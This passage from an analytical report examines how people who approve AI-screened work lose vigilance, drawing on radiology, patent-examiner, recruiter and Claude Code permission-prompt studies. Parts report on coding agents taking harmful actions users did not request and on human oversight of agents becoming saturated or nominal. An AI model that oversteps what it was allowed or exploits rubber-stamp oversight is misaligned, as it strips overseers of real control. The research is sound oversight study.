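| Taib and colleagues | 71% | 39% | 2.2 |
| Alberdi and colleagues, unmarked cancers | 46% | 21% | 1.8 |

About seven or eight defects would then take effect, instead of six. The same approver working without an evaluator would let through 15 of the original 50. So even if the approver becomes much worse at finding missed defects when the evaluator flags nothing, the two together can still catch far more defects than the approver alone.

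Results from real screening are consistent with that. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports on a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 per 1,000 with the standard procedure, in which two people read each mammogram without AI. The difference could be due to chance, but it indicates that AI-supported screening was no worse by the trial's standard. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same.

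However, the trial compared whole procedures. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one reader and high-risk ones to two, and also supported the readers' decisions. The better overall result therefore doesn't show how well readers did on the cancers the AI missed. They could have done worse on those and still done better overall, because the AI helped them find others.

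An evaluator that misses a large share of the defects can make reviewers do worse than they would without it. In the 2004 mammography experiment, the program missed two thirds of the cancers, and the readers who saw its output did worse overall than those who didn't. The same could happen to an approver whose evaluator becomes less sensitive over time, since the absence of flags might reassure them just as much as before.

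### From images to text and code

All of these experiments used images. A mammogram reader can see all four pictures at once, and any visible sign of cancer is in them. The double refund may not be visible in that sense. Someone could read every line of the new code and miss it unless they worked out what happens when a customer clicks twice. If people think less about what they are looking at when the machine flags nothing, as the circuit-board experiment suggests, the effect could be larger for code than for images.

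The effect could also be smaller outside radiology. Someone approving code can run the program, write a test or ask the developer a question, none of which requires spotting the fault by eye. Someone approving a contract or report can do some of this too, such as checking a figure against its source. The percentages from radiology are therefore a poor guide to what a particular team will miss.

The participants in these experiments also had to examine each item and knew that researchers would study their answers. They weren't rubber-stamping as this report defines it, so their results show how the absence of flags affects people who still examine the work. An approver at work can press Approve without opening the file, and any misses that result would add to those measured in the experiments.

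Participants saw flagged and unflagged items side by side. An approver who receives only passed items has no red marks to distract them from the rest of the work, which might help. But they also don't see the evaluator's wrong flags, which could remind them that it makes mistakes.

Machine errors were far more common in the experiments than they would be in most workplaces. Taib and colleagues used a set in which the AI had missed 14 of 40 cancers. In the example, 10 of 865 passed items are defective, so an approver would encounter a missed defect about once every 87 items. Frequent errors might put people on their guard, in which case the experiments understate the problem. But researchers often choose difficult cases to get enough machine errors, and people may defer to a machine more readily on those than on ordinary work.

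Most participants also had little time to get used to the machine. The circuit-board task took about 90 minutes, and the readers in the 2026 mammography study used the AI for one round of 60 cases. An approver may work with the same evaluator for months and could learn which kinds of fault it tends to miss and check for those, but only if somebody tells them about the faults that got through.

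## Why attention falls when screened work keeps proving sound

Over those months, an approver rarely finds a defect. Of the 865 passed items in the example, 855 are sound, so a careful reader spends nearly all their time confirming that the evaluator was right. Researchers have several explanations for why people in this position check less well. Approvers may turn to other work, stop expecting defects, rely on the evaluator as they might on a colleague, or lose the skill for lack of practice. They may also be right to check less.

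### Other work takes the attention

For *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a PC flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main task, participants did tracking and fuel management by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to notice those themselves.

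For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures. That group included people whose routine was consistently poor, which suggests that predictability matters as well as quality.

When participants only had to watch for malfunctions, they noticed the routine's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. So competition between tasks seems to cause the problem. For the colleague who approves refund changes, the competing task might be their own code. If they neglect it, somebody will soon complain, but a fault that the evaluator missed may not show up for months.

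The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* proposed one model for complacency and automation bias, with attention central to both. It reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes eye-tracking studies in which people who missed automation errors had looked less at the relevant part of the screen. But it also cites two failed attempts to fix this by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen, so putting the information in front of people is apparently not enough.

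Competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation, though. In the circuit-board study, inspection was the only task, and people who inspected boards after the robot still found fewer defects.

### Defects become rare

Screening also makes defects rarer, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later studies that found the effect in radiologists, airport security staff and drivers.

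In the example, screening cuts the defect rate from 1 in 20 items to about 1 in 87. We can't estimate from Wolfe's figures how many more defects an approver would then miss, because his comparison started from a much higher rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of them. The approver may already have been missing many defects at 1 in 20, so the drop to 1 in 87 could do less harm than the jump from 7% to 30% suggests.

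Part of the effect may come from a sensible adjustment. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is defective, after the approver notices something suspicious, are:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (how common the clue is in defective items / how common it is in sound ones)

Before screening, the odds that a change is faulty are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Among changes that pass screening, they are 10 to 855, or 1 to 85.5. Suppose the colleague rejects a change only if it is more likely to be faulty than sound. Before screening, a clue justifies rejection if it is more than 19 times as common in faulty changes as in sound ones. After screening, it has to be more than 85.5 times as common, so the colleague needs evidence 4.5 times as strong to reject a change.

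Psychologists use the term "criterion shift" for a change in how much evidence people demand. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), is about these shifts. The mammogram readers in the 2004 experiment may have made such a shift when they became less willing to recall any unmarked case.

Requiring more evidence before querying a change is reasonable when defects are rarer, but waiting until the change is more likely faulty than sound is a bad rule. If a missed fault costs thousands of dollars and a query takes the developer ten minutes, the colleague should ask even about changes that are probably fine.

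People may also stop concentrating. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they blame most misses of the rarer targets on drifting attention. Wolfe and colleagues found that making people respond more slowly didn't help them detect rare targets. That would fit this explanation, because slowing people down should have helped if they missed targets only because they hurried.

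The rarity of flaws would affect approvers even if they didn't know an AI evaluator existed, so it could add to any false reassurance they get from seeing no flags. But these experiments, like the radiology ones, all involve visual searches, so their figures may not carry over to code.

### Relying on the first checker

People sometimes put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In classic experiments, people pulled less hard on a rope when others were pulling too. An approver shares the checking with the evaluator, so the approver might put less effort into it.

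In a 2022 experiment by Dietlind Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, pairs of people checked the quality of chemicals one after the other, while each also did two other tasks. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports that second checkers who saw the results of a highly reliable first checker verified much less and found fewer defects. Second checkers who couldn't see those results didn't cut back. The checkers who cut back put no extra effort into the parallel task they alone were responsible for, so they hadn't simply shifted their attention to other work.

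Cymek then repeated the comparison with inspection as the only task. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise among similar-looking Fs. Only a tenth of the images contained an E. In the first experiment, some of the 60 participants worked alone and others worked as the first or second member of a pair, without seeing their partner's marks. Those in pairs searched as long and as widely as those who worked alone.

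In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Cymek had scripted them, so that they showed every target in the first 240 images and none of the nine targets in the last 80:

| Role | Seconds per image | Found of the last nine targets | False alarms in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 7.6 | 3.21 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.00 | 3.8 |
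| Second inspector, who saw marks | 7.0 | 3.05 | 0.4 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people who worked alone. So the gap between the two inspectors may come largely from first inspectors trying harder because a partner would see their marks. First inspectors did spend more time than solo inspectors, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). An AI evaluator has no such reason to try harder, so a team that puts one in the first position shouldn't count on that extra effort.

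The clearest change was that second inspectors raised fewer false alarms than either of the other groups. They may have become more reluctant to add a mark where a reliable partner had left none. They also agreed less that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.2 on a seven-point scale, against 6.1 for first inspectors). That difference was borderline, but it suggests that some people knew they were making less effort.

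Pairs still did much better than individuals. They found 71% of targets in the first experiment, compared with 40% for people who worked alone, and about six of the last nine in the second experiment, compared with about three. The pair figure for the second experiment is partly artificial, because Cymek added each second inspector's finds to those of a real first inspector whose marks the second inspector had never seen. Second inspectors might have searched differently if a real partner's marks had been on the screen.

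Adding a second person doesn't always improve monitoring. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who monitored an automated system at the same time as a partner individually found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

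The first checker's apparent reliability also affects how carefully the second person checks. Cymek cites a study of document checking in which the second person spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague, but not after a less reliable one. An evaluator with a good record could therefore make loafing more likely, although most of this evidence concerns people who check work after other people.

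### Losing practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a task takes away the practice people need to take over when the automation fails. Those moments are often the hardest, so people whose skills have declined need more skill than before.

In the example, the approver finds about four defects per 1,000 items instead of 35, and so has far fewer chances to learn what a defect looks like.

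*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI detection. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

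Because the AI was switched off in all of these procedures, nothing it displayed could have distracted the doctors. But the procedures were not randomly assigned, so a seasonal change, or a change in which patients had a colonoscopy without AI, could also explain some of the fall. Three months also seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have formed a habit of waiting for the AI to point something out, which they might lose just as quickly.

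AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from trainees who had learned with AI detection, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Beginners can learn what to look for from a tool that points out growths. But an approver who receives only passed items doesn't learn this way, because the flagged work goes back to its producer.

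### When it makes sense to check less

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to much of the early research on complacency. A person with several things to watch can't watch all of them all the time, so even an ideal monitor will miss some failures. Checking less often is a fault only if the rate of checking falls below the optimal rate. Merritt and colleagues also note that some researchers infer complacency only when a person has missed an error, which makes the definition circular.

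For an approver, a simple cost model shows when a thorough read is worthwhile. Reading a passed item pays if:

residual defect rate × approver's sensitivity × loss per defect > cost of reading

Suppose each defect that takes effect costs $2,000, reading an item takes $10 of the approver's time, and the approver catches 70% of the defects in passed items. Reading is then worth 1.16% × 70% × $2,000, or about $16 per item, and it pays. Small changes can reverse that:

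| What changes | Value of reading one passed item | Does it pay at $10? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $16 | Yes |
| Evaluator catches 50% of defects | $40 | Yes |
| Evaluator catches 95% of defects | $4 | No |
| Approver catches 40% of defects in passed items | $9 | No |
| Approver bears half of the loss | $8 | Not for the approver |

With these figures, reading the passed items costs more than it saves once the evaluator catches more than about 88% of defects. At 95%, only two or three defects reach the approver per 1,000 items. Letting them through would cost about $5,000, while reading all the passed items would cost almost $8,600 and prevent about $3,500 of losses. An approver who stops reading at that point is doing what a sensible manager would want. Their signature is still a rubber stamp, and the organisation should stop requiring it or stop calling it a check.

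The 40% row is also realistic, since it matches the earlier example in which the evaluator left mostly subtle defects. Reading everything would be worthwhile for such an approver only with a quicker or better way to check.

The last row is different because the organisation and the approver have different best choices. Reading all 865 items costs $8,650 and prevents seven defects, which saves the organisation $14,000. If the approver bears the full cost of reading but only half of the losses, reading saves them only $7,000, so it is rational for them to sign without reading. That leaves the organisation $5,350 worse off.

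In that situation, a better evaluator can make the final result worse. If it catches 75% of defects, reading is worth just over $10 to this approver, so they read everything and about four defects per 1,000 items take effect. If it improves to 80%, they stop reading and ten take effect. For fewer defects to take effect than at 75%, the evaluator would have to catch more than 92.5%.

### Whether better AI lowers effort

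Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model and tests it on recruiters. In the model, an AI gives each job candidate a score s between 0 and 1. The recruiter can follow the score, or pay a cost C to find out for certain whether the candidate is good. The probability that a candidate is good, given the score, is:

P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

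Here p is the share of candidates who are good and a is the AI's precision. If a is 1, the score carries no information. As a rises, good candidates' scores cluster closer to 1 and poor candidates' scores closer to 0. A correct decision is worth 1, and the effort of checking subtracts C. The recruiter therefore checks only if the probability that a candidate is good, given the score, lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, following the AI is safe enough. A more precise AI pushes that probability closer to 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks less often.

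Suppose half of the candidates are good and a check uses up a tenth of the value of a correct decision. If the AI's precision, a, is 2, the AI alone would be right 75% of the time, the recruiter checks 80% of candidates, and together they are right 99.0% of the time. If a is 3, the AI alone would be right 87.5% of the time, but the recruiter checks only 41% of candidates and their joint accuracy falls to 98.4%. At higher precision, joint accuracy rises again.

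So better AI can lead to worse decisions, but in this example the loss is small and the recruiter does about half as many checks. When the effort of checking is included, the recruiter is better off with the better AI. The model assumes that a check always reveals the truth, but real people sometimes miss errors even when they check.

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, purely on the candidates' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters received either no AI or one that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they knew which. They could also practise with their AI and get feedback before the 32 applications that counted. After he excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, the main estimates were:

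| AI's accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72.3% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 | 75.4% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time than those with the 75% AI, as the theory predicts, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the 75% AI made people work harder than that the 85% AI made them lazy. Recruiters in all groups opened about the same number of sections per application, so those with the 75% AI probably spent their extra ten seconds thinking about the information or puzzling over a recommendation they disagreed with.

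The claim that the worse AI led to better decisions is weaker. The difference in accuracy, 75.4% versus 74.4%, could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also reflected the recruiters' confidence, the worse AI had a borderline advantage (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more controls). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also points out that the instructions varied in more than the percentages. For example, they described one AI as performing "very well" and the other "well", and the wording alone might have affected how hard people worked.

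Collins's more basic objection is that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, so the recruiters who used it would have done better to follow every recommendation. On this task, more alert recruiters might have wrongly overridden it more often. Approvers can do similar damage by sending back sound work.

The results for the near-perfect AI don't fit the cost model well either, because recruiters kept checking its suggestions when they could have earned a larger bonus by accepting them all. They knew the AI was almost never wrong, yet they spent almost as long on each application as people without AI and overrode it about 15% of the time. They may have felt that a client who paid by the hour expected them to check.

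### What the approver can't easily know

The cost model assumes that approvers know how good their evaluator is, but they usually don't. Suppose an approver who would catch 70% of any defects carefully reads 100 passed items and finds none. This would happen about 44% of the time with an evaluator that catches 80% of defects, and 13% of the time with one that catches 50%. A clean run is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator is good, and an approver who stops reading because of it also stops collecting evidence that could correct the mistake.

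Approvers can also underestimate the value of reading when a few defects do most of the harm. Suppose that out of every 1,000 missed defects, 999 cost $1,000 each and one costs $1 million. The average loss is about $2,000, so reading is still worth $16 per item. But an approver who has seen only the common kind will value it at $8 and stop reading. With ten missed defects per 1,000 items, the million-dollar defect turns up about once in 100,000 items, so many approvers will never see it and their experience will seem to confirm that they were right to stop.

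The evaluator can also change. If an update reduced its sensitivity from 95% to 50%, the value of reading a passed item would rise from $4 to $40. An approver who had sensibly stopped reading would see slightly more passed items than before and would have no obvious reason to start again. In the flight simulation, people whose automatic routine kept changing were better at noticing its failures, perhaps because they could never settle on how far to trust it. An approver whose evaluator has long been stable gets no such warning, even if the next update will change it.

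## How volume and time pressure affect approvals

Many approvers don't have time to read an item carefully, even when they think it worthwhile. Suppose the 1,000 items in the example arrive every working day, 865 of them pass the evaluator, and six approvers each have six hours a day for approvals. Together they have 2,160 minutes a day, or 2.5 minutes per item. If the producers then use AI to triple their output, 2,595 items pass and the approvers have 50 seconds for each.

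A proper read may take much longer. If it takes ten minutes, the approvers can read 216 items a day and have to sign the rest unread. Suppose they choose the 216 at random and catch 40% of the defects in them, like the careful approver in the earlier example:

| | 865 passed items a day | 2,595 passed items a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time available per item | 2.5 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Share of items read properly | 25% | 8% |
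| Approvers needed to read everything | 24 | 72 |
| Defects that the evaluator missed | 10 | 30 |
| Defects that the approvers catch | 1 | 1 |
| Defects that take effect | 9 | 29 |

The approvers catch one defect a day in both cases because they work the same hours. A manager who tracks only the defects caught would see no change, even though the number of defects that take effect has more than tripled.

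The approvers could instead give every item an equal, hurried look. With 2.5 minutes per item, that works better than reading a quarter of them properly if the hurried look catches more than 10% of the missed defects. With 50 seconds, it needs to catch more than about 3%. This is easy for obvious faults, but the evaluator has left mostly subtle ones. Following a refund through the code takes a minimum amount of time, and an approver who stops sooner learns almost nothing about whether the customer gets paid twice.

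### Why the shortage ends in approvals

Approvers who run out of time could leave items in the queue, but people would soon notice. If the six approvers read each item properly before approving it, they would get through 216 a day. By the end of the first week they would have more than 3,000 unread items, and developers would be asking when their changes could go out. A careless approval, by contrast, goes unnoticed unless it lets through a fault that later causes trouble.

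Rejecting an item also creates work that approving it would avoid. To send back the refund change, the colleague has to find the fault, explain it, answer the developer's objections and read the new version. If all that takes 20 minutes, it uses up the time for eight other items at 2.5 minutes each, or 24 if a longer queue leaves only 50 seconds for each. A query about something that turns out to be fine can take nearly as long, which discourages people from asking when they are only slightly suspicious.

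### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The US Patent Office has a similar imbalance. The law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner must grant the patent unless they can state a reason to reject it. A grant needs essentially no justification, while even a weak rejection takes longer to write and leads to more work later if the applicant replies.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, tested how less review time affects patent examiners. No AI had screened the applications, so the results concern time pressure rather than trust in a machine.

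The office sets how many hours an examiner should spend on an application, and each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts that time by roughly 10 to 15%. For applications about artificial intelligence, an examiner at the lowest grade in the study gets 45.1 hours and one at the highest gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

Senior examiners might grant more patents for other reasons, such as lenient people staying in the job longer. Frakes and Wasserman therefore compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotions, using almost 1.2 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. Examiners spend different lengths of time at each grade, which helped them separate the effect of promotion from that of experience. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical unit, so promoted examiners shouldn't get better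 ones.

Examiners' grant rates rose with every promotion. From the lowest grade to the highest, the time per application fell by about half, and an examiner's grant rate rose by 18.6 percentage points in the main estimate and by 10.3 points after a separate adjustment for years of experience. These are large effects, given that the office granted 68% of applications overall.

The grant rate jumped when examiners reached the top grade and then fell gradually. After nine years in that grade, it was more than five percentage points below its level on arrival. Examiners seem to have become better at finding grounds for rejection with practice, and then to have lost some of that improvement whenever a promotion cut the time they had for each application. They kept getting pay rises within the top grade while their grant rates fell, so higher pay doesn't explain the jumps.

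Obviousness rejections declined most, and they were the slowest to prepare. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to find several earlier documents that each cover part of it, then argue that a skilled person would have combined them. Obviousness accounted for 45% of rejections on average, and this share fell by about five points between the lowest and highest grades. People who approve AI-screened work may also drop the slowest checks first, such as tracing a double refund, which takes longer than spotting a badly named variable.

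The extra grants could be sound if hurried examiners were only dropping petty objections. To check, the researchers looked at about 172,000 US patents whose applicants had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. On average, 44% succeeded at both foreign offices, but the rate was seven percentage points lower for patents from examiners at the highest grade than for those from examiners at the lowest. The foreign offices make mistakes too, but this gap suggests that many of the extra grants were of doubtful quality.

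The last two promotions also let examiners sign some or all of their decisions without a superior's review, which remains a weakness of the study. Grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, where the formal review rules stayed the same, but supervisors may have informally started to check less. Frakes and Wasserman think reduced review is the less likely explanation, because it doesn't account for why obviousness rejections fell most or why grant rates declined again after each promotion. I expect the effect to go in the same direction for approvers of AI-screened work, but not to be the same size, since patent examiners have hours for each case and the approvers in the example have minutes.

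### When refusing is the quick way out

At a health insurer, the quickest way to finish a case may be to refuse it. Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* describes a dispute over PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), software that the US insurer Cigna used to review and deny claims. A lawsuit filed in July 2023 alleges that Cigna used it to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law requires. The plaintiffs say that Cigna's doctors didn't look at patients' files, although the company's rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025).

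If that is true, the doctors were rubber-stamping rejections that the software had proposed, so their mistakes would be commission errors rather than omission errors. A large number of cases could push people towards either kind of error, depending on which decision takes less work.

No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. Cigna asked the judge to dismiss the case, and at the end of March 2025 he let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go ahead. He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). By late August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed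 an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The court has scheduled the trial for November 2027.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The most direct evidence on high-volume approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before running a command, which can mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

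So the same users do push back on some requests. A plan is a natural place to stop and think, while a permission prompt interrupts work already under way. But plans probably also need changing more often than commands do.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. About half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks turned off.

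To find out what people would catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

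Just 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through the classifier behind "auto mode", an AI system that decides whether to allow each action, and it blocked 937 (89%). The published figures give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
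| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column matters most for an approver who sees only passed items. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, people blocked six, or about 5%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If these testers had reviewed every command the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

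Testers did better on the commands that the classifier caught, blocking 15% of them. If testers and the classifier had made unrelated mistakes, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116, but they caught six. This tendency to miss the same commands is the covariance described earlier. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance if each test counts as a separate observation, but this is less certain if many testers saw the same few commands.

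The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognise. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start, in which case the drop overstates how much any one person's attention declined.

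Real approvers might do worse or better than these testers did. Nobody had told the testers that an AI was screening the commands, so the 5% doesn't include any effect of false reassurance from a clean result. An approver who knows about the screening might do even worse. But the code wasn't the testers' own, and a mistake would have had few consequences for them. Someone whose main job is to approve work, and who is accountable for the results, might check more carefully.

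Anthropic was also announcing the classifier as its new default when it published the study, so it had an interest in a result that favoured the product. Its earlier, more cautious post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The post calls switching to the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The testers in the 2026 study evidently weren't approving that carefully, but the sample provides little evidence about people who do.

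Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, may have used different modes for different work, and had their sessions graded for harm by another AI model.

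### Fatigue, habit or lack of time

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the existing term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people approve prompt after prompt and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It is a position paper that draws on other people's research and presents no new measurements.

Behaviour described as "fatigue" can come from habit as well as tiredness. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands may approve the next one automatically without being tired. A rest might help a tired approver but wouldn't necessarily break the habit. An approver with 50 seconds per item may simply have too little time to do the job, even if they are neither tired nor clicking out of habit. The Claude Code experiment doesn't separate tiredness from habit, and it tested the effect of repeated prompts, not of a deadline.

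Mitchell and colleagues also point out that users of AI agents both want the agent to finish their task and are supposed to supervise it. As in the flight simulation, one role can take attention away from the other. This dual role also means that the 97% approval rate may not apply to a colleague with no stake in releasing a particular change.

People can give fewer careful approvals and still be supervising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes measurements by Anthropic which suggest that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often, but also interrupt them more often. These users may be watching for signs of trouble instead of judging every step. An approver who receives finished work can't supervise this way, because it's too late to interrupt the agent.

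If attention does run out, asking a person to approve more can make the result less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows how with a simulation. An automatic guard sends the riskier actions of a coding agent to a human reviewer and lets the rest go ahead. The reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews exceeds a set capacity, and then gets worse with every further item:

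reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (items reviewed − capacity))

In this simulation, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 catches every dangerous action among the first 50 items, about 80% of them at item 60, and only 20% from item 90 onwards. Sending all 125 actions to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 72% of the actions let 22% through, because the reviewer was fresher when checking the dangerous ones. With a capacity of 25, sending everything let 57% through, while the best policy, which sent 64% of the actions, let 42% through.

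Turan says this result follows from an assumed curve that nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The actions were also unusually risky, since by his labels two thirds of them needed a person's approval or should have been blocked. The best share to send to reviewers could be quite different where only one passed item in 87 is defective. In either setting, a routine approval that takes only a few seconds still does harm if it leaves the reviewer less attention for the next item.

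### Whether review becomes nominal

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that human review becomes nominal once the amount of work persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. He writes the condition for real review as:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that need review, L is the time a proper review of one item takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. With 865 items at ten minutes each, the reviewers in the example need 8,650 minutes a day but have 2,160, so the load is four times their capacity. If output triples, the load rises to 12 times their capacity.

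Adding reviewers would help only for a while if the load grows by a constant percentage each year. If it grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers once delays the overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Naito therefore prefers to limit how much work enters the queue, which can rise suddenly. According to his figures, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

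A more accurate evaluator doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If output triples and the evaluator misses half as many defects per 1,000 items, the same approvers receive 15 missed defects a day instead of 10, and they have a third as much time to check each item.

Naito describes his inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and "nominal" may be too strong a word for a moderate overload. In the example, approvers with four times too much work still catch a defect a day if they read some items properly, but would catch almost none if they glanced at every item too briefly to notice anything. Both groups violate the inequality by the same amount, so it can't be used to identify which one is still checking.

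The argument about growth also assumes that anyone can submit work, as with patents or court filings. A company that reviews its own employees' code can slow them down or postpone a release, but only if somebody notices that the reviewers are overloaded. The usual figures may not reveal this, because the six approvers still clear their queue every day and the number of items they approve has tripled. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" to mean that AI agents are working faster than people can review, and warns that this can go on unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

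## Who answers for an approval, and what disagreement costs

An approver who has enough time still has to decide whether to raise a doubt, and they risk more blame for wrongly blocking a change than for wrongly approving one. Suppose the colleague approves the refund change and it pays customers twice. The AI evaluator missed the fault too, so the colleague and the manager who chose the tool can both point to its clean review. If the colleague instead blocks the change and it turns out to be sound, the evaluator was right and the colleague alone is responsible for the delay. The developer will know whom to complain to, whereas nobody may ever trace a double refund back to the approval.

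A simple model shows how this can affect an approver who has read an item and noticed something odd. Let q be the chance that the item is defective, given what they have noticed. Let A be the personal cost of approving a defective item, R the personal cost of rejecting a sound one, and W the trouble of writing a justification for a rejection. Rejecting is better for the approver if:

q × A > (1 − q) × R + W, or q > (R + W) / (A + R)

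Suppose full blame for a defect would be ten times as bad for the approver as blame for a needless rejection (R = 1), but only half of all defects lead anyone back to the approver. A is then 5. If the evaluator's clean result halves the blame, A falls to 2.5. Writing a justification costs 0.25. For the organisation, suppose a defect costs $2,000, as before, and a needless rejection costs $100 in delay. The last column uses the odds from the earlier example, where 10 passed items are defective and 855 are sound:

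| Whose costs decide | Chance of a defect that justifies rejection | How many times as common a clue must be in defective items |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's | 4.8% | 4 |
| The approver's, with sole blame and no written reason | 16.7% | 17 |
| The approver's, with shared blame and no written reason | 28.6% | 34 |
| The approver's, with shared blame and a written reason for rejecting | 35.7% | 48 |

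In the last row, the approver needs evidence about 11 times as strong as the organisation would want. These costs are invented, and the result could reverse if approvers expected to lose their jobs over a missed defect. A could then be so large that they would send back too much sound work.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

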